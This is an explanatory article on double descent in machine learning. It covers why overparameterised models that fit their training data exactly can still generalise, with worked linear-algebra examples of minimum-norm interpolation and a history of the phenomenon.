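# Double descent and minimum-norm interpolation: when models with more parameters than data points generalise better than smaller ones

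## What are interpolation and the bias–variance trade-off?

Double descent is a pattern in how a statistical model's error on new data changes as the model grows. The error first falls, then rises as the model comes close to reproducing its training data exactly, and in many cases falls again as the model grows further. The second fall surprised many researchers because statisticians had long taught that a model with enough adjustable numbers to match its data perfectly would predict badly. That teaching was based mostly on ideas worked out for models with far fewer adjustable numbers than data points.

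### Training error and test error

Supervised learning starts from n examples, each of which pairs an input x with a label y. The input might be the pixels of a photograph and the label the animal in it, or the input might be facts about a house and the label its price. A learning procedure turns these training examples into a predictor, a function that guesses the label of any input. Most predictors belong to a family with a fixed form and p adjustable numbers, called parameters. A straight line has two (a slope and an intercept), and a large neural network has billions. Fitting, or training, means choosing parameter values that bring the guesses close to the labels.

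Training error is the average error over the n examples used to fit the predictor. For numerical labels, the error on each example is usually the squared difference between prediction and label; for categories, training error is often the share of wrong answers. Test error is the same average over new examples from the same source. A user cares only about test error, but the fitting procedure has only the training examples, and much of learning theory concerns the gap between training and test error. In practice, analysts estimate test error by holding some labelled examples back from the fit and scoring the predictor on those.

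### Linear regression as a set of equations

Linear regression predicts a label with a weighted sum of p features, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₚxₚ. The features are known properties of the input, and the weights, or coefficients, are the parameters. Each training example gives one equation, which sets the weighted sum of its features equal to its label, so n examples give n equations in p unknowns.

Exactly one line passes through two points with different x-values, because a line has two unknown coefficients and each point supplies one equation. If a third point, at another x-value, does not lie on that line, no line fits all three. The standard remedy is least squares, which picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. Adding x² as a feature gives three coefficients for three equations, so exactly one curve of the new form passes through all three points. This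 is still linear regression, because the formula is linear in the coefficients. Adding x³ as well gives four coefficients, so infinitely many curves pass through the points.

A linear model with p coefficients and n training examples is underparameterised when p < n, and usually no choice of coefficients fits every label. At p = n there is normally exactly one perfect fit. When p > n the model is overparameterised and normally has infinitely many perfect fits, so a further rule has to pick one. The usual choice is the minimum-norm rule, which takes the coefficients with the smallest sum of squares. Exceptions arise when two training examples have identical features but different labels, which rules out an exact fit at any p, or when a feature is redundant, such as temperature in Fahrenheit beside temperature in Celsius, and so adds a coefficient without adding flexibility.

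Interpolation means fitting every training label exactly. The interpolation threshold is the model size at which this first becomes possible. In linear regression with one output, that is where the number of parameters p equals the number of data points n, so the ratio γ = p/n is 1. Counting equations also gives a rough guide for neural networks. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019) expect a network with one output to need at least as many parameters as data points, and a network with several outputs to need that number times the number of outputs. By this count, ImageNet, which has about a million photographs in about a thousand categories, would need about a billion parameters. Many ImageNet networks had fewer than that in 2019, so even a very large model can be below its threshold.

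### Label noise

Labels are rarely an exact function of the input. For example, someone may label a photo of a wolf as a husky, or a seller may give a relative a discount on a house. The standard model is y = f(x) + ε, where f is the true relationship and ε is label noise, a random error with mean zero and variance σ². Even a predictor equal to f would have a test error of σ², because ε is unpredictable. The excess risk is the test error minus σ².

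Exact fits look dangerous because the data contain noise. When the number of data points n is much larger than the number of parameters p, no choice of coefficients can fit every point exactly, and the random errors partly cancel in the compromise. An interpolating fit leaves no residuals, so the coefficients absorb all the noise ε in the training set.

### Bias and variance

Suppose an analyst could collect a fresh training set of size n many times over and refit the same kind of model each time. Call one such fit h(x), and call the average of all of them ḡ(x). At any input x, the miss of a single fit splits into two pieces:

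h(x) − f(x) = [h(x) − ḡ(x)] + [ḡ(x) − f(x)].

Square both sides and average over the training sets. The cross term vanishes, because ḡ(x) − f(x) is the same for every training set while h(x) − ḡ(x) averages to zero by the definition of ḡ. What remains, after adding the noise in the new label and averaging over x, is the bias–variance decomposition:

expected test error = σ² + squared bias + variance.

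Bias is the error that remains when a model's fits are averaged over many possible training sets. Variance is the error that comes from the fit changing between one training set and the next. For squared error, the two add exactly. For the error rate in classification, they combine in a more complicated way, and a biased estimate still gives the right answer if it falls on the correct side of the boundary between categories.

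In the Caltech lecture *Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, Abu-Mostafa (2012) gave a small numerical example. The true function is f(x) = sin(πx) for x between −1 and 1, which is one full wave. The training set is two points at random positions on the curve. Course notes from Georgia Tech (2024) use the same example, where only bias and variance remain to compute because the labels have no noise. One model is a constant, which least squares places halfway between the two labels. The other is a straight line through both points, so p = n = 2 and the line interpolates.

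| Model | Parameters | Average training error | Squared bias | Variance | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Straight line | 2 | 0 | 0.21 | 1.69 | 1.90 |

The best possible line has an error of 0.20 against the whole wave, compared with 0.50 for the best possible constant. But two points are too few to find a good line, so the fitted line has about two and a half times the test error of the fitted constant, despite matching the training points perfectly. Most of the extra error comes from pairs of points that are close together. If both are near x = 1, the line through them follows the local slope of the curve, roughly −π, and predicts about 6.3 at x = −1, where the true value is 0. With hundreds of points this would stop happening, and the line would have a clearly lower error than the constant. Abu-Mostafa concludes that the size of a model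 should match the amount of data available, regardless of the complexity of what it is meant to describe. Every label in this example was correct, so an exact fit at p = n can have a large test error even without noise.

### The U-shaped curve

The same arithmetic, applied to a whole sequence of models, gives the textbook curve. Suppose the true relationship really is linear in the p features and the labels are noisy. For p up to n, Abu-Mostafa gives the expected training error of least squares as σ²(1 − p/n), and the expected error on fresh labels at the same inputs as σ²(1 + p/n). With σ² = 1 and 100 data points, a model with 10 features has a training error of 0.90 and a fresh-label error of 1.10. At 50 features the figures are 0.50 and 1.50, and at 100 features they are 0 and 2. Training error improves all the way down to zero while the error that matters gets steadily worse. (At new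 inputs the penalty is larger still, especially as p approaches n.)

So each extra feature adds about σ²/n to the variance, and it lowers test error only if it reduces squared bias by more than that. The first few useful features usually reduce squared bias a lot and later ones reduce it less and less, but the variance added per feature does not shrink. As the number of features p grows, test error falls, reaches a minimum, and rises again. This is the U-shaped curve, and for decades the standard advice was to choose the model size at its lowest point.

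Finding the bottom means restricting the model, commonly in one of two ways. An analyst can use fewer features, which lowers p, or keep all the features and penalise large coefficients. Ridge regression, the most common method of the second kind, minimises the sum of squared misses plus λ times the sum of squared coefficients, where the analyst chooses λ. A larger λ pulls the coefficients toward zero, which adds some bias and removes some variance. Any λ above zero normally prevents an exact fit to noisy labels.

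Belkin and colleagues quote a standard textbook's warning that a model with zero training error is overfitted and "will typically generalize poorly". *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) quotes an earlier page of the same book, which describes interpolating fits as "unlikely to predict future data well at all".

The warning depends on an extra assumption, that variance keeps rising as p grows. The decomposition does not imply this, because it is an identity that holds for any predictor of any size. The assumption was well supported for p below n, the range nearly everybody was studying. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, explains double descent by noting that the variance can explode near the interpolation threshold and then fall again, and that the U-shape is incomplete once exact fits are possible.

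Random features let an experimenter raise p past the threshold while the data stay the same. The experimenter randomly draws many nonlinear functions of the original input x and fits an ordinary linear model to their values. One popular choice is waves with random frequencies; another is max(v₁x + v₂, 0) with random v₁ and v₂, which is the basic unit of many neural networks. The functions stay fixed after the draw and only their weights are fitted, so the model is a two-layer neural network with its first layer frozen. All the algebra of linear regression still applies, and p can be 10 or 10,000 for the same data.

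### Exact fits that predict well

By the late 2010s, people who trained neural networks were ignoring the warning against zero training error and getting good results. Belkin and colleagues describe the field's working rule as making the network large enough to reach zero training error easily.

In 2017, Zhang and colleagues trained popular neural networks on a standard set of images whose labels they had replaced with random ones. The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly but had high error on new images, since there was nothing to learn. With the original labels, the same networks had low training error and low test error. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain why this counts heavily against one defence of the older view. According to that defence, a network with millions of parameters might be less flexible than it looks,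 because training may only ever reach a small, well-behaved set of functions. But a procedure that can fit arbitrary labels is not restricted in any sense that the classical theory can use, and it still generalised well with the original labels.

Interpolation is harder to explain when some labels are wrong. Zhang's group also trained networks to fit images perfectly when a significant share of the labels were false, and the networks still classified new images with respectable accuracy. Bartlett and colleagues cite this result as the motivation for their own work. Classical guarantees cannot cover such a case, for a reason Sterkenburg and colleagues set out in general form. These guarantees establish good prediction by showing that the gap between training and test error shrinks as the amount of data grows. Suppose one label in ten is wrong in both the training and test data. The best possible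 classifier then has a test error of 10%. An interpolating classifier has a training error of zero and a test error of at least 10%, so the gap is at least ten points however much data there is. But an interpolating classifier with a test error of 11% would be close to the best possible, even though its gap would be 11 points.

This is not unique to neural networks. The statistician Cosma Shalizi gives a much older example in *Interpolation in Statistical Learning, or, Memorizing the Training Data*. The one-nearest-neighbour rule gives each new input the label of the most similar training example. Its training accuracy is perfect, since the example most similar to a training point is that point itself, and with enough data its error is at most twice the best achievable. In the one-in-ten case its error is about 18%, because the prediction misses whenever exactly one of the two labels, the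 neighbour's or the new input's, is wrong. That is much worse than the best achievable error, but the rule is still useful. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) calls this level of overfitting *tempered*, between benign fits, which are right almost everywhere, and catastrophic ones, which are wrong almost everywhere.

None of this shows that exact fitting is best. When Zhang's group switched off the usual restraints on their networks, including a penalty on the weights much like ridge regression's, accuracy on new images was still very good but slightly worse. So evidence that a large model beats a small one doesn't show that fitting the large model exactly beats fitting it with a penalty. The puzzle is why exact fits work at all. Infinitely many functions pass through every training point, including those with false labels, and most of them predict badly between those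 points, yet the ones that training produces often predict well.

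## What did Belkin and colleagues find in 2019, and what had been seen before?

In 2019 Belkin and colleagues fitted models of many sizes to the same data, going far past the interpolation threshold, and plotted test error against model size. Test error followed the textbook U-shaped curve up to the threshold, then fell again, typically to below the bottom of the U. They named this shape the double descent curve. To explain it, they proposed that a larger model contains more functions that fit the data exactly, so a procedure that favours smooth functions can find a smoother one.

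### Random features on handwritten digits

The cleanest experiments used random features, because linear algebra gives the fitted model directly and the results don't depend on how well training went. The data were 10,000 images from MNIST, a collection of scanned handwritten digits, each stored as 28 × 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. The features were p waves of the form exp(i v·x), where x is the image and each wave has its own random v. The coefficients are complex numbers, and p counts each of them once. Belkin and colleagues fitted them by ordinary least squares for p up to 10,000 and by the minimum-norm rule for larger p.

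At small p, the test error followed a U-shaped curve. It then rose to a peak at p = n = 10,000, where the classifier had no predictive ability. Beyond the peak, accuracy improved sharply and surpassed that of the best model with p < n. The norm of the coefficients also peaked at p = n, then fell steadily.

The improvement never reversed. As p grows without limit, the random-wave model becomes a kernel machine, an older method that predicts with a weighted sum of n bell-shaped bumps, one centred on each training image. Its n weights are the solution of n equations, so Belkin and colleagues could compute the limit directly. The kernel machine performed better than the random-wave model did at any finite p they tried.

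The same curve appeared with 10,000 examples each of small photographs (CIFAR-10), photographed house numbers (SVHN), recorded speech (TIMIT) and newsgroup posts. Replacing the waves with functions of the form max(v·x, 0) made little difference on MNIST and SVHN. Belkin and colleagues took the random-feature curves from single runs, which they justified by saying that the results hardly varied. On SVHN they also added a tiny ridge penalty, λ = 0.000004, because computing the exact fit became unstable near the threshold, p = n.

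Apart from that one numerical fix, the experiments compare unpenalised models, with the best small one at the bottom of the U and the best large one at the far right. They leave open whether an exact fit beats a penalised fit of the same size. The practice that motivated the paper doesn't settle this either. In a talk that November, *Predictive models from interpolation*, Hsu (2019), who co-wrote the paper, paraphrased the advice of the deep learning researcher Ruslan Salakhutdinov: choose a network large enough to overfit the training data easily, then add regularisation. The paper cites Salakhutdinov's lecture for only the first half of that advice.

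### Neural networks, forests and boosting

In a random-feature model, only the last layer is trained. Belkin and colleagues also trained every weight of an ordinary neural network with one hidden layer, using 4,000 MNIST images. With 784 inputs, H hidden units and 10 outputs, the network has 785H + 10(H + 1) parameters. The expected threshold is 4,000 × 10 = 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units. Test error peaked there and fell again in larger networks.

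This experiment is less clean, because Belkin and colleagues changed the training recipe at the threshold. Small networks are hard to train well because gradient descent, which improves the weights in small steps, often ends at a poor solution that depends on the random starting weights. Below the threshold, they therefore started each network from the trained weights of the next smaller one, with random values only for the added units, a method they call weight reuse. They also cut the step size by 10% every 500 passes through the data, and stopped training once the network classified every training image correctly, or after 6,000 passes. Above the threshold, networks started from random weights, kept a fixed step size and always trained for 6,000 passes. Some of the bend in the curve may come from this switch. When they ran a version on MNIST with random starting weights at every size,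 the results were much noisier and training error no longer fell steadily with size, but the double descent was still clearly visible.

They also tried methods other than neural networks. A decision tree sorts inputs by a sequence of questions about single features and gives one prediction for each final group, or leaf. A tree with n leaves can fit n examples exactly, so adding more leaves doesn't help. Past that point, they enlarged the model by averaging several exactly fitting trees that differ through random choices in their construction. This average, called a random forest, also fits every training point. Test error on 10,000 MNIST images again showed a double descent when plotted against the number of leaves up to that point and the number of trees after it.

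Boosting gave a similar result. This method adds small trees of at most ten leaves one after another, each correcting the errors left by the sum so far, until the sum fits the data. Belkin and colleagues then averaged several such sums. Double descent was clear when they kept 85% of each correction and much fainter when they kept 10%, which works as a form of regularisation. In both experiments the horizontal axis measures one kind of size before the threshold and another after it, a choice that later critics re-examined.

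### Why a larger model might find a better exact fit

Every model past the interpolation threshold has zero training error, so training error cannot explain why the larger ones predict better. Belkin and colleagues explain the improvement in three steps.

Adding features to a model can lower the smallest sum of squared coefficients that fits the data exactly, but can't raise it. If some set of coefficients on 10,000 features fits the data, the same coefficients fit it with 20,000 features, with zeros for the new ones. However, the sum of squares can fall even when the function stays the same. If every feature were duplicated, splitting each coefficient equally between the two copies would halve the sum of squares without changing any predictions. Multiplying the norm (the square root of the sum of squares) by the square root of p, the number of features, cancels this effect and makes the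 comparison fair.

The rescaled norm approximates the measure of how irregular a function is for the kernel machine at the end of the double descent curve, so a smaller norm means a smoother function. Belkin and colleagues illustrate this with 10 data points on a line, fitted exactly with random functions of the form max(v₁x + v₂, 0). With 40 features, the rescaled norm is about 695 and the fitted curve swings widely between the points. With 4,000 features, the norm is about 159 and the curve looks much smoother, though it is still made of straight pieces. As the number of features p grows, the fit approaches the smoothest exact fit, which no finite set of random features is guaranteed to contain.

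Finally, smooth functions suit real problems. A small change to the image of a 7 usually leaves it a 7, so among all functions that agree with the training data, a smooth one is likely to generalise well. Belkin and colleagues describe this as a form of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts, with smoothness rather than a low parameter count as the measure of simplicity. Some later readers have missed this preference for smoothness. *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, an article on parsimony in modelling, presents double descent as evidence that models can be robust without any expressed preference for parsimony. But in the random-feature experiments, Belkin and colleagues explicitly instructed the computer to pick the smallest coefficients.

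The explanation relies most on its last step, which is the only one that depends on the data. The smallest norm would fall with p even if the labels were coin flips, and then no model of any size could predict better than chance. So a falling norm alongside a falling test error fits the explanation but doesn't establish it. The explanation also requires the function being learned to have a small norm.

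Belkin and colleagues illustrated this with functions on a circle built from waves, using 256 training points and averaging over 20 repetitions, with and without label noise. Test error peaked at p = 256 and ended lower on the far right than at the bottom of the U. They had designed the example so that the preference for small norms matched the problem. The true function gives wave k a weight proportional to 1/k², the random draw picks wave k with probability proportional to 1/k², and the norm penalises rare waves more heavily. By this measure, the true function's norm is exactly 1. Nothing guarantees such a match for digits, speech and text, where the evidence is that test error did fall.

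The argument is weaker still for neural networks, which are trained by gradient descent rather than by computing a minimum-norm solution directly. Gradient descent does reach the minimum-norm solution if only the last layer learns and its weights start at zero. For networks in which every layer learns, Belkin and colleagues call the preference for small norms "conjectured" and say the behaviour of training is not fully understood. Random forests become smooth in a different way, by averaging many jagged trees.

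### What the theorem proves

The authors back the argument with a theorem. Suppose that the training inputs fall uniformly at random in a d-dimensional cube, and that every label equals f(x) exactly, with no noise. Suppose also that f belongs to the class of functions that a Gaussian kernel machine can represent, and write ‖f‖ for its norm in that class. Then, with high probability, any function h in the class that fits all n examples satisfies, everywhere in the cube,

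|h(x) − f(x)| < A · exp(−B (n / log n)^(1/d)) · (‖f‖ + ‖h‖),

where A and B are positive constants.

The proof uses the difference h − f between the fit and the true function, which is zero at every training point because both functions match the labels there. Its norm is at most ‖f‖ + ‖h‖, so it is fairly smooth. As data accumulate, the largest gap between training points shrinks, and a smooth function that is zero on both sides of a small gap cannot get far from zero inside it. The guarantee is best for the minimum-norm fit, whose norm is at most ‖f‖ because f also fits the data exactly.

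This justifies preferring small norms, but it explains very little about the experiments. The bound depends on the amount of data only through (n / log n)^(1/d). With MNIST's 784 dimensions, that quantity is about 1.009 for 10,000 images and about 1.002 for ten. So unless B is enormous, the guarantee is practically the same after ten thousand images as after ten, and raising the quantity to 2 would take more than 10²³⁶ images. But in one or two dimensions, the bound tightens very quickly as n grows.

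The theorem assumes inputs spread evenly over the whole 784-dimensional cube, but real digits don't fill it. Most grids of pixels look like static, and handwriting probably varies in far fewer than 784 ways. If it varied in ten, the same quantity at n = 10,000 would be about 2.0. That is a sensible reason to expect better behaviour than the theorem guarantees, though the theorem doesn't prove it.

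The assumption of perfect labels is more serious. With noise, h − f at a training point equals the error in that label instead of zero, so the proof fails at its first step. The true function f also no longer fits the data exactly, so the minimum-norm exact fit may have a much larger norm than f. Belkin and colleagues state that the bound covers only the noiseless case, and they point to experiments for noisy labels. Yet noisy labels are the reason exact fitting had looked risky. The theorem also does not explain the peak in the curve or give a condition under which the second descent goes below the first.

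### Why the curve had gone unnoticed, according to its authors

Belkin and colleagues thought common practices had hidden the second descent. Statisticians working with linear models usually used a small, fixed set of features, so they had no reason to increase p past n. Those who used richer families of functions nearly always added smoothing or a penalty, which can prevent an exact fit and flatten the peak. Random features were introduced to approximate kernel machines with less computation, but they save computation only when p is much smaller than n, so few people ran them at p = n or beyond.

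The double descent curve was also hard to see in neural networks. Small networks train erratically, which blurs the left side of the curve. The peak covers a narrow range of sizes, so an experimenter who skips that range will conclude that bigger networks are always better. Most practitioners also use early stopping, which ends training when the error on held-out data stops improving. This acts as a regulariser and tends to remove the peak.

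Belkin and colleagues cautioned that the classical U-shaped curve was the more appropriate guide for the many ImageNet networks that were still too small to interpolate their training data.

### Earlier sightings

Double descent had been seen before 2019, although Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019) call the curve a "previously unknown pattern" in the opening summary of the journal version of *Reconciling modern machine-learning practice and the classical bias–variance trade-off*. The article itself cites four earlier papers that had seen the transition in neural networks, and in a letter to the same journal, *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020) traced the pattern back to 1989. Some popular accounts, such as *Understanding "Deep Double Descent"*, wrongly credit Belkin's group with the discovery.

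The oldest case on their list is an experiment by Vallet, Cailton and Refregier. They trained a classifier on artificial data by minimum-norm linear regression, which they called the pseudo-inverse solution. When they held the model fixed and varied the number of examples, the error had the double-descent shape. Their companion paper, *Solving the problem of overfitting of the pseudo-inverse solution for classification learning* (1989), connected the overfitting to the spread of the eigenvalues of the data's covariance matrix and showed that regularisation helps.

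A learning curve plots error against the number of examples. Near the threshold, it implies that extra data can make predictions worse. But it can't show that a large model beats a small one, because the model's size is fixed. Physicists who studied learning in this period plotted error against the ratio n/p (the inverse of γ) and assumed that only the ratio mattered. In 1990 Opper and colleagues proved, for particular settings with very large p, that the pseudo-inverse solution improves as soon as the ratio moves away from 1 in either direction. According to *Homophily modulates double descent generalization in graph convolution networks*, a 1993 review by Watkin and colleagues contains a figure of the same curve.

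Researchers in pattern recognition, the branch of engineering that sorts signals and images into classes, saw the peak in their own methods, including Fisher's linear discriminant. This standard rule for separating two classes is equivalent to minimum-norm regression when computed with a pseudo-inverse. The *trunks example* on the teaching site 37steps shows the discriminant's error spiking at exactly 50 features when there are 50 training objects. Raudys and Duin analysed the effect in 1998. The same year, Skurichina and Duin found that adding random features could improve a model at the peak, as one would expect from the double descent curve, since the additions push p past n. *Regularisation of Linear Classifiers by Adding Redundant Features* recommends this as a remedy.

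Then in 2000 Duin published plots of error against the number of features p on real data, with the number of data points n fixed. They showed the second descent nearly two decades before it was named. Loog and colleagues describe them as quite similar to the 2019 curves and as the first of their kind.

The earlier work may have made so little impression partly because of the advice students in the field received. 37steps' *curse of dimensionality* describes a long-standing rule of thumb to cut the number of features to at most half the number of examples before computing a classifier. The rule came from Thomas Cover's result that, with fewer examples than dimensions, a linear rule can reproduce every possible labelling in a two-class problem, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the rule is any good. Someone who followed this advice would never use enough features to reach the peak in test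 error, or to see the error fall again beyond it. This agrees with the explanation Belkin and colleagues gave, except that some people had looked there anyway.

The early work also showed that whether a peak appears depends on the fitting rule as well as on p and n, a point the 2019 paper mostly passes over. In Duin's experiments, the linear support vector machine, which picks the boundary with the widest margin between two classes, showed no peak in error. Instead, the error changed steadily in one direction. Calculations from the early 1990s gave the same result for a closely related method.

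### Neural networks before 2019

Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, came closest to the later picture, though their results are less favourable to large models. They began with linear regression trained by gradient descent and derived the test error at each moment of training. This error spiked where n equals p, and the spike grew as training continued.

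They then moved to a network with one hidden layer. A "teacher" network with 30 hidden units generated 300 training examples, with noise as strong as the signal. "Student" networks with between 1 and 16,326 hidden units learned from these examples, at first by adjusting only the output layer. The damage from long training peaked near 300 hidden units, where the number of trained parameters equals the number of examples. When the experimenters stopped training each network at the point where it generalised best, the largest network did best. After long training, the best student had only about 60 hidden units, or about 5 when both layers learned. In these runs, error peaked and then fell again as the networks grew, but it never fell below its first minimum.

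With much cleaner labels, where the signal was ten times as strong as the noise, the largest network generalised best even without early stopping. The same happened on 1,024 real images of 7s and 9s, although Advani and Saxe could run only 5,000 passes through the data, which made the peak smaller. So there was already evidence in 2017 that the level of label noise determines whether an unpenalised large model beats the best small one. The 2019 paper offers much less evidence on this, because its main curves use data whose labels are mostly correct.

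Spigler, Geiger and colleagues (2018), in *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning*, found the pattern in deeper networks, with five hidden layers, trained to tell odd from even MNIST digits. As the network grew, test error fell, rose to a sharp cusp, and then declined slowly up to the largest size they tested. Early stopping removed the cusp. They compared the threshold at which a network has just enough freedom to fit every training example to jamming, the point at which sand or grain packs so tightly that it can no longer shift. Networks above the threshold have more freedom than they need to fit the data.

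Spigler and colleagues also found that the threshold was not at p = n. On random labels it grew in proportion to the number of examples. On real digits it came at far fewer parameters and grew more slowly as data were added, presumably because real labels follow a pattern that a network can exploit. Belkin and colleagues, by contrast, had found the peak of their own network where the number of parameters equalled the number of equations to be satisfied. Spigler and colleagues also noted a difference from earlier physics work on the perceptron, a network with no hidden layer, where theorists had found the same cusp but test error eventually rose again as the size increased.

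Loog and colleagues accept that the 2019 findings go significantly beyond minimum-norm regression, citing the two-layer networks and the random forests. The network results were less new than that suggests, given the work of 2017 and 2018. Advani and Saxe had also anticipated the small-norm explanation, arguing that gradient descent leaves the weights unchanged in directions where there are no data, which keeps them small in very large models. The larger contribution of 2019 was to describe many methods, from random Fourier features to random forests, with one curve, and to claim that test error is typically lowest at its far end. The random-feature model approaches a kernel machine as p grows, which offered a reason for test error to keep falling. Most of the earlier work had only shown test error recovering from a peak.

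## Which of the many perfect fits does the minimum-norm rule choose?

Belkin and colleagues' explanation of the second descent depends on which of the infinitely many exact fits the computer returns. A short formula gives the fit that the minimum-norm rule chooses.

### The formula and its geometry

Write the n training inputs as the rows of a matrix X, which then has n rows and p columns, and collect the labels in a list y. A list of coefficients b fits the data exactly when Xb = y. As long as no training input is a weighted sum of the others, the exact fit with the smallest sum of squares is

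β̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

The matrix XXᵀ has n rows and n columns, however large p is. Its entries are the dot products between pairs of training inputs, which measure how similar the inputs are. Solving n equations gives n weights, a = (XXᵀ)⁻¹y, one for each training example. The coefficients β̂ = Xᵀa are the sum of the training inputs, weighted by a. Multiplying β̂ by X gives back y, so the fit is exact.

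Pythagoras's theorem shows that every other exact fit has a larger norm. Suppose b also fits the data, and let v = b − β̂. Both fits make the same predictions on the training data, so Xv = 0, which means that v is at right angles to every training input. Since β̂ is a weighted sum of training inputs, v is at right angles to β̂ as well, and

‖b‖² = ‖β̂‖² + ‖v‖²,

where ‖b‖² is the sum of squared coefficients.

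Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, describe the exact fits to n training points with p features as a flat set with p − n dimensions. With 100 training points and 1,000 features, the data fix the coefficients along 100 directions and leave 900 free, and the minimum-norm rule sets the coefficients to zero along all 900. Even when the labels have no noise, the fit therefore misses any part of the true relationship that lies in those directions. If the features are independent Gaussian variables with equal variance, the minimum-norm coefficients are on average n/p times the true ones, or a tenth in this example.

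The smallest example has one data point with label y = 2 and p features, all equal to 1. An exact fit needs p coefficients that add up to 2. Here XXᵀ = p, so the formula gives a = 2/p. Every coefficient is therefore 2/p, and the sum of their squares is p × (2/p)² = 4/p. This sum is 4 with one feature, 2 with two and 0.04 with a hundred, while the prediction at the training point stays at 2.

### Perfect fits that predict badly

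Suppose that the true coefficients for the same data point with two features are (1, 1), which is also the minimum-norm fit. The vector (1, −1) is at right angles to the training input, so adding any multiple t of it gives coefficients (1 + t, 1 − t) that still add up to 2 and fit the data perfectly. At a new input (1, 0), the right answer is 1 and the prediction is 1 + t. If new inputs have independent features with mean zero and variance 1, the excess risk is 2t², so a model can fit the training data perfectly and still have arbitrarily large test error.

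The same trick works for neural networks. Wein and Wojtowytsch (2026) point out in *The Double Descent and Runge Phenomena in Overparametrized Polynomial Interpolation* that a large enough network can fit the real training set plus many extra points with made-up labels. The network still fits the real data perfectly, but its predictions elsewhere can be meaningless.

If exact fitting guarantees nothing, a small norm might still guarantee something. Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, proved a result of this kind for Gaussian inputs. Choose any limit B at least as large as the norm of the true coefficients. Then, with high probability, every exact fit with norm at most B has a test error of no more than about

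B² × (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₚ) / n,

where the s's are the covariance eigenvalues, so their sum is the total variance of the features. The guarantee covers all exact fits below the limit at once, including ones that training might reach by accident, which is good evidence that the norm itself matters and not some other property of β̂.

If each feature has variance 1, the variances sum to p, and the bound is at least p/n times the squared norm of the true coefficients. With ten times as many features as data points, that is usually far larger than the error from always predicting zero. The bound becomes useful when most features have very small variance.

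### How training and ridge regression reach the same fit

Nobody has to ask for the minimum-norm solution explicitly. Gradient descent on the squared error starts from some coefficients b and repeatedly replaces them with

b + tXᵀ(y − Xb),

where t is the step size and y − Xb lists the current misses. Hastie and colleagues give a short proof that, when b starts at zero, this converges to β̂:

1. Each step adds a weighted sum of the training inputs, with weights proportional to the misses. Starting from zero, b is therefore always a weighted sum of training inputs, and so is its limit.
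2. If t is at most one divided by the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX, the misses shrink to zero and the limit fits the data exactly.
3. Only one exact fit is a weighted sum of training inputs. If there were two, their difference would be a weighted sum of training inputs and also at right angles to all of them. It would then be at right angles to itself, and only the zero vector is.

In the two-feature example with t = 1/4, gradient descent moves the coefficients from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), then (0.75, 0.75), and on towards (1, 1). If it starts from (5, 0), it ends at (3.5, −1.5), which also adds up to 2. The steps never change the part of the coefficients that is at right angles to the training inputs, so gradient descent finds the exact fit closest to where it began. When it begins at zero, that is the minimum-norm fit.

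This gives one link to neural networks. In some very large networks, training barely moves the weights from their random starting values, so the output is nearly a linear function of the changes in the weights. Those changes start at zero, so gradient descent approximately finds the minimum-norm changes that fit the data. Hastie and colleagues caution that this holds only when the weights hardly move. Most networks also learn their features during training, so the result could be quite different for them.

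Ridge regression reaches the same fit from another direction. If the penalty λ applies to the sum of squared coefficients and the training error is an average over n points, the ridge solution is

β̂(λ) = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + nλI)⁻¹y,

where I is the identity matrix. As λ goes to zero, this becomes the formula for β̂, hence the name "ridgeless". In the one-point example, each ridge coefficient is 2/(p + λ). With two features and λ = 1, the prediction at the training point is 1.33 instead of 2, and with λ = 0.01 it is 1.99. With 100 features, even λ = 1 gives a prediction of 1.98. The same penalty has less effect in a larger model.

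The penalty is zero in the limit, but the minimum-norm fit still behaves as if it had one. Han and Xu (2026), in *The Distribution of Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolators*, made this precise for p > n with n and p of comparable size. They compared the minimum-norm fit with ridge regression in a much simpler problem, where the analyst observes each true coefficient directly, scaled by the spread of its feature and with some Gaussian noise added. The two estimates have nearly the same distribution if the simpler problem has a suitable noise level and a penalty τ that solves

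s₁/(s₁ + τ) + s₂/(s₂ + τ) + … + sₚ/(sₚ + τ) = n.

When every eigenvalue is 1, the solution is τ = p/n − 1. The hidden penalty is 0.1 with 10% more parameters than data points, and 1 with twice as many. Ridge regression in the simpler problem then multiplies each observation by 1/(1 + τ) = n/p, the same shrinkage that the geometry gives. The data and the size of the model determine τ, so it may not be the best penalty for the problem.

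### Infinitely many random features

The same formula explains why a random-feature model's predictions approach a limit as p grows. The prediction at a new input x is a weighted sum of the dot products between the features of x and the features of each training input. It depends on the features only through these dot products and the ones in XXᵀ. Dividing them all by p leaves the prediction unchanged and turns each one into an average over p random draws, which approaches a fixed value as p grows, by the law of large numbers.

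As the number of random waves grows, the average that Belkin and colleagues' waves give for two inputs x and x′ approaches exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2), the Gaussian kernel. This kernel gives two inputs at distance 1 a similarity of 0.61, and two at distance 3 a similarity of 0.01. With 10,000 waves, each average is typically off by about 0.01. The fit approaches the kernel machine that outperformed the random-wave models of every size on the handwritten digits.

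### Minimising a different norm

The sum of squares is only one way to measure the size of a set of coefficients. The square root of that sum is the ℓ2 norm, and the sum of absolute values is the ℓ1 norm. Suppose that the single training point has features (1, 2) and label 2. The minimum-ℓ2 fit is (0.4, 0.8), which uses both features. The minimum-ℓ1 fit is (0, 1), which uses only the feature that does more per unit of coefficient. Ju, Lin and Liu (2020), in *Overfitting Can Be Harmless for Basis Pursuit, But Only to a Degree*, prove that some minimum-ℓ1 fit always has at most n coefficients that aren't zero. The minimum-ℓ2 fit typically has small weights on nearly every feature. (Basis pursuit is another name for minimum-ℓ1 interpolation.)

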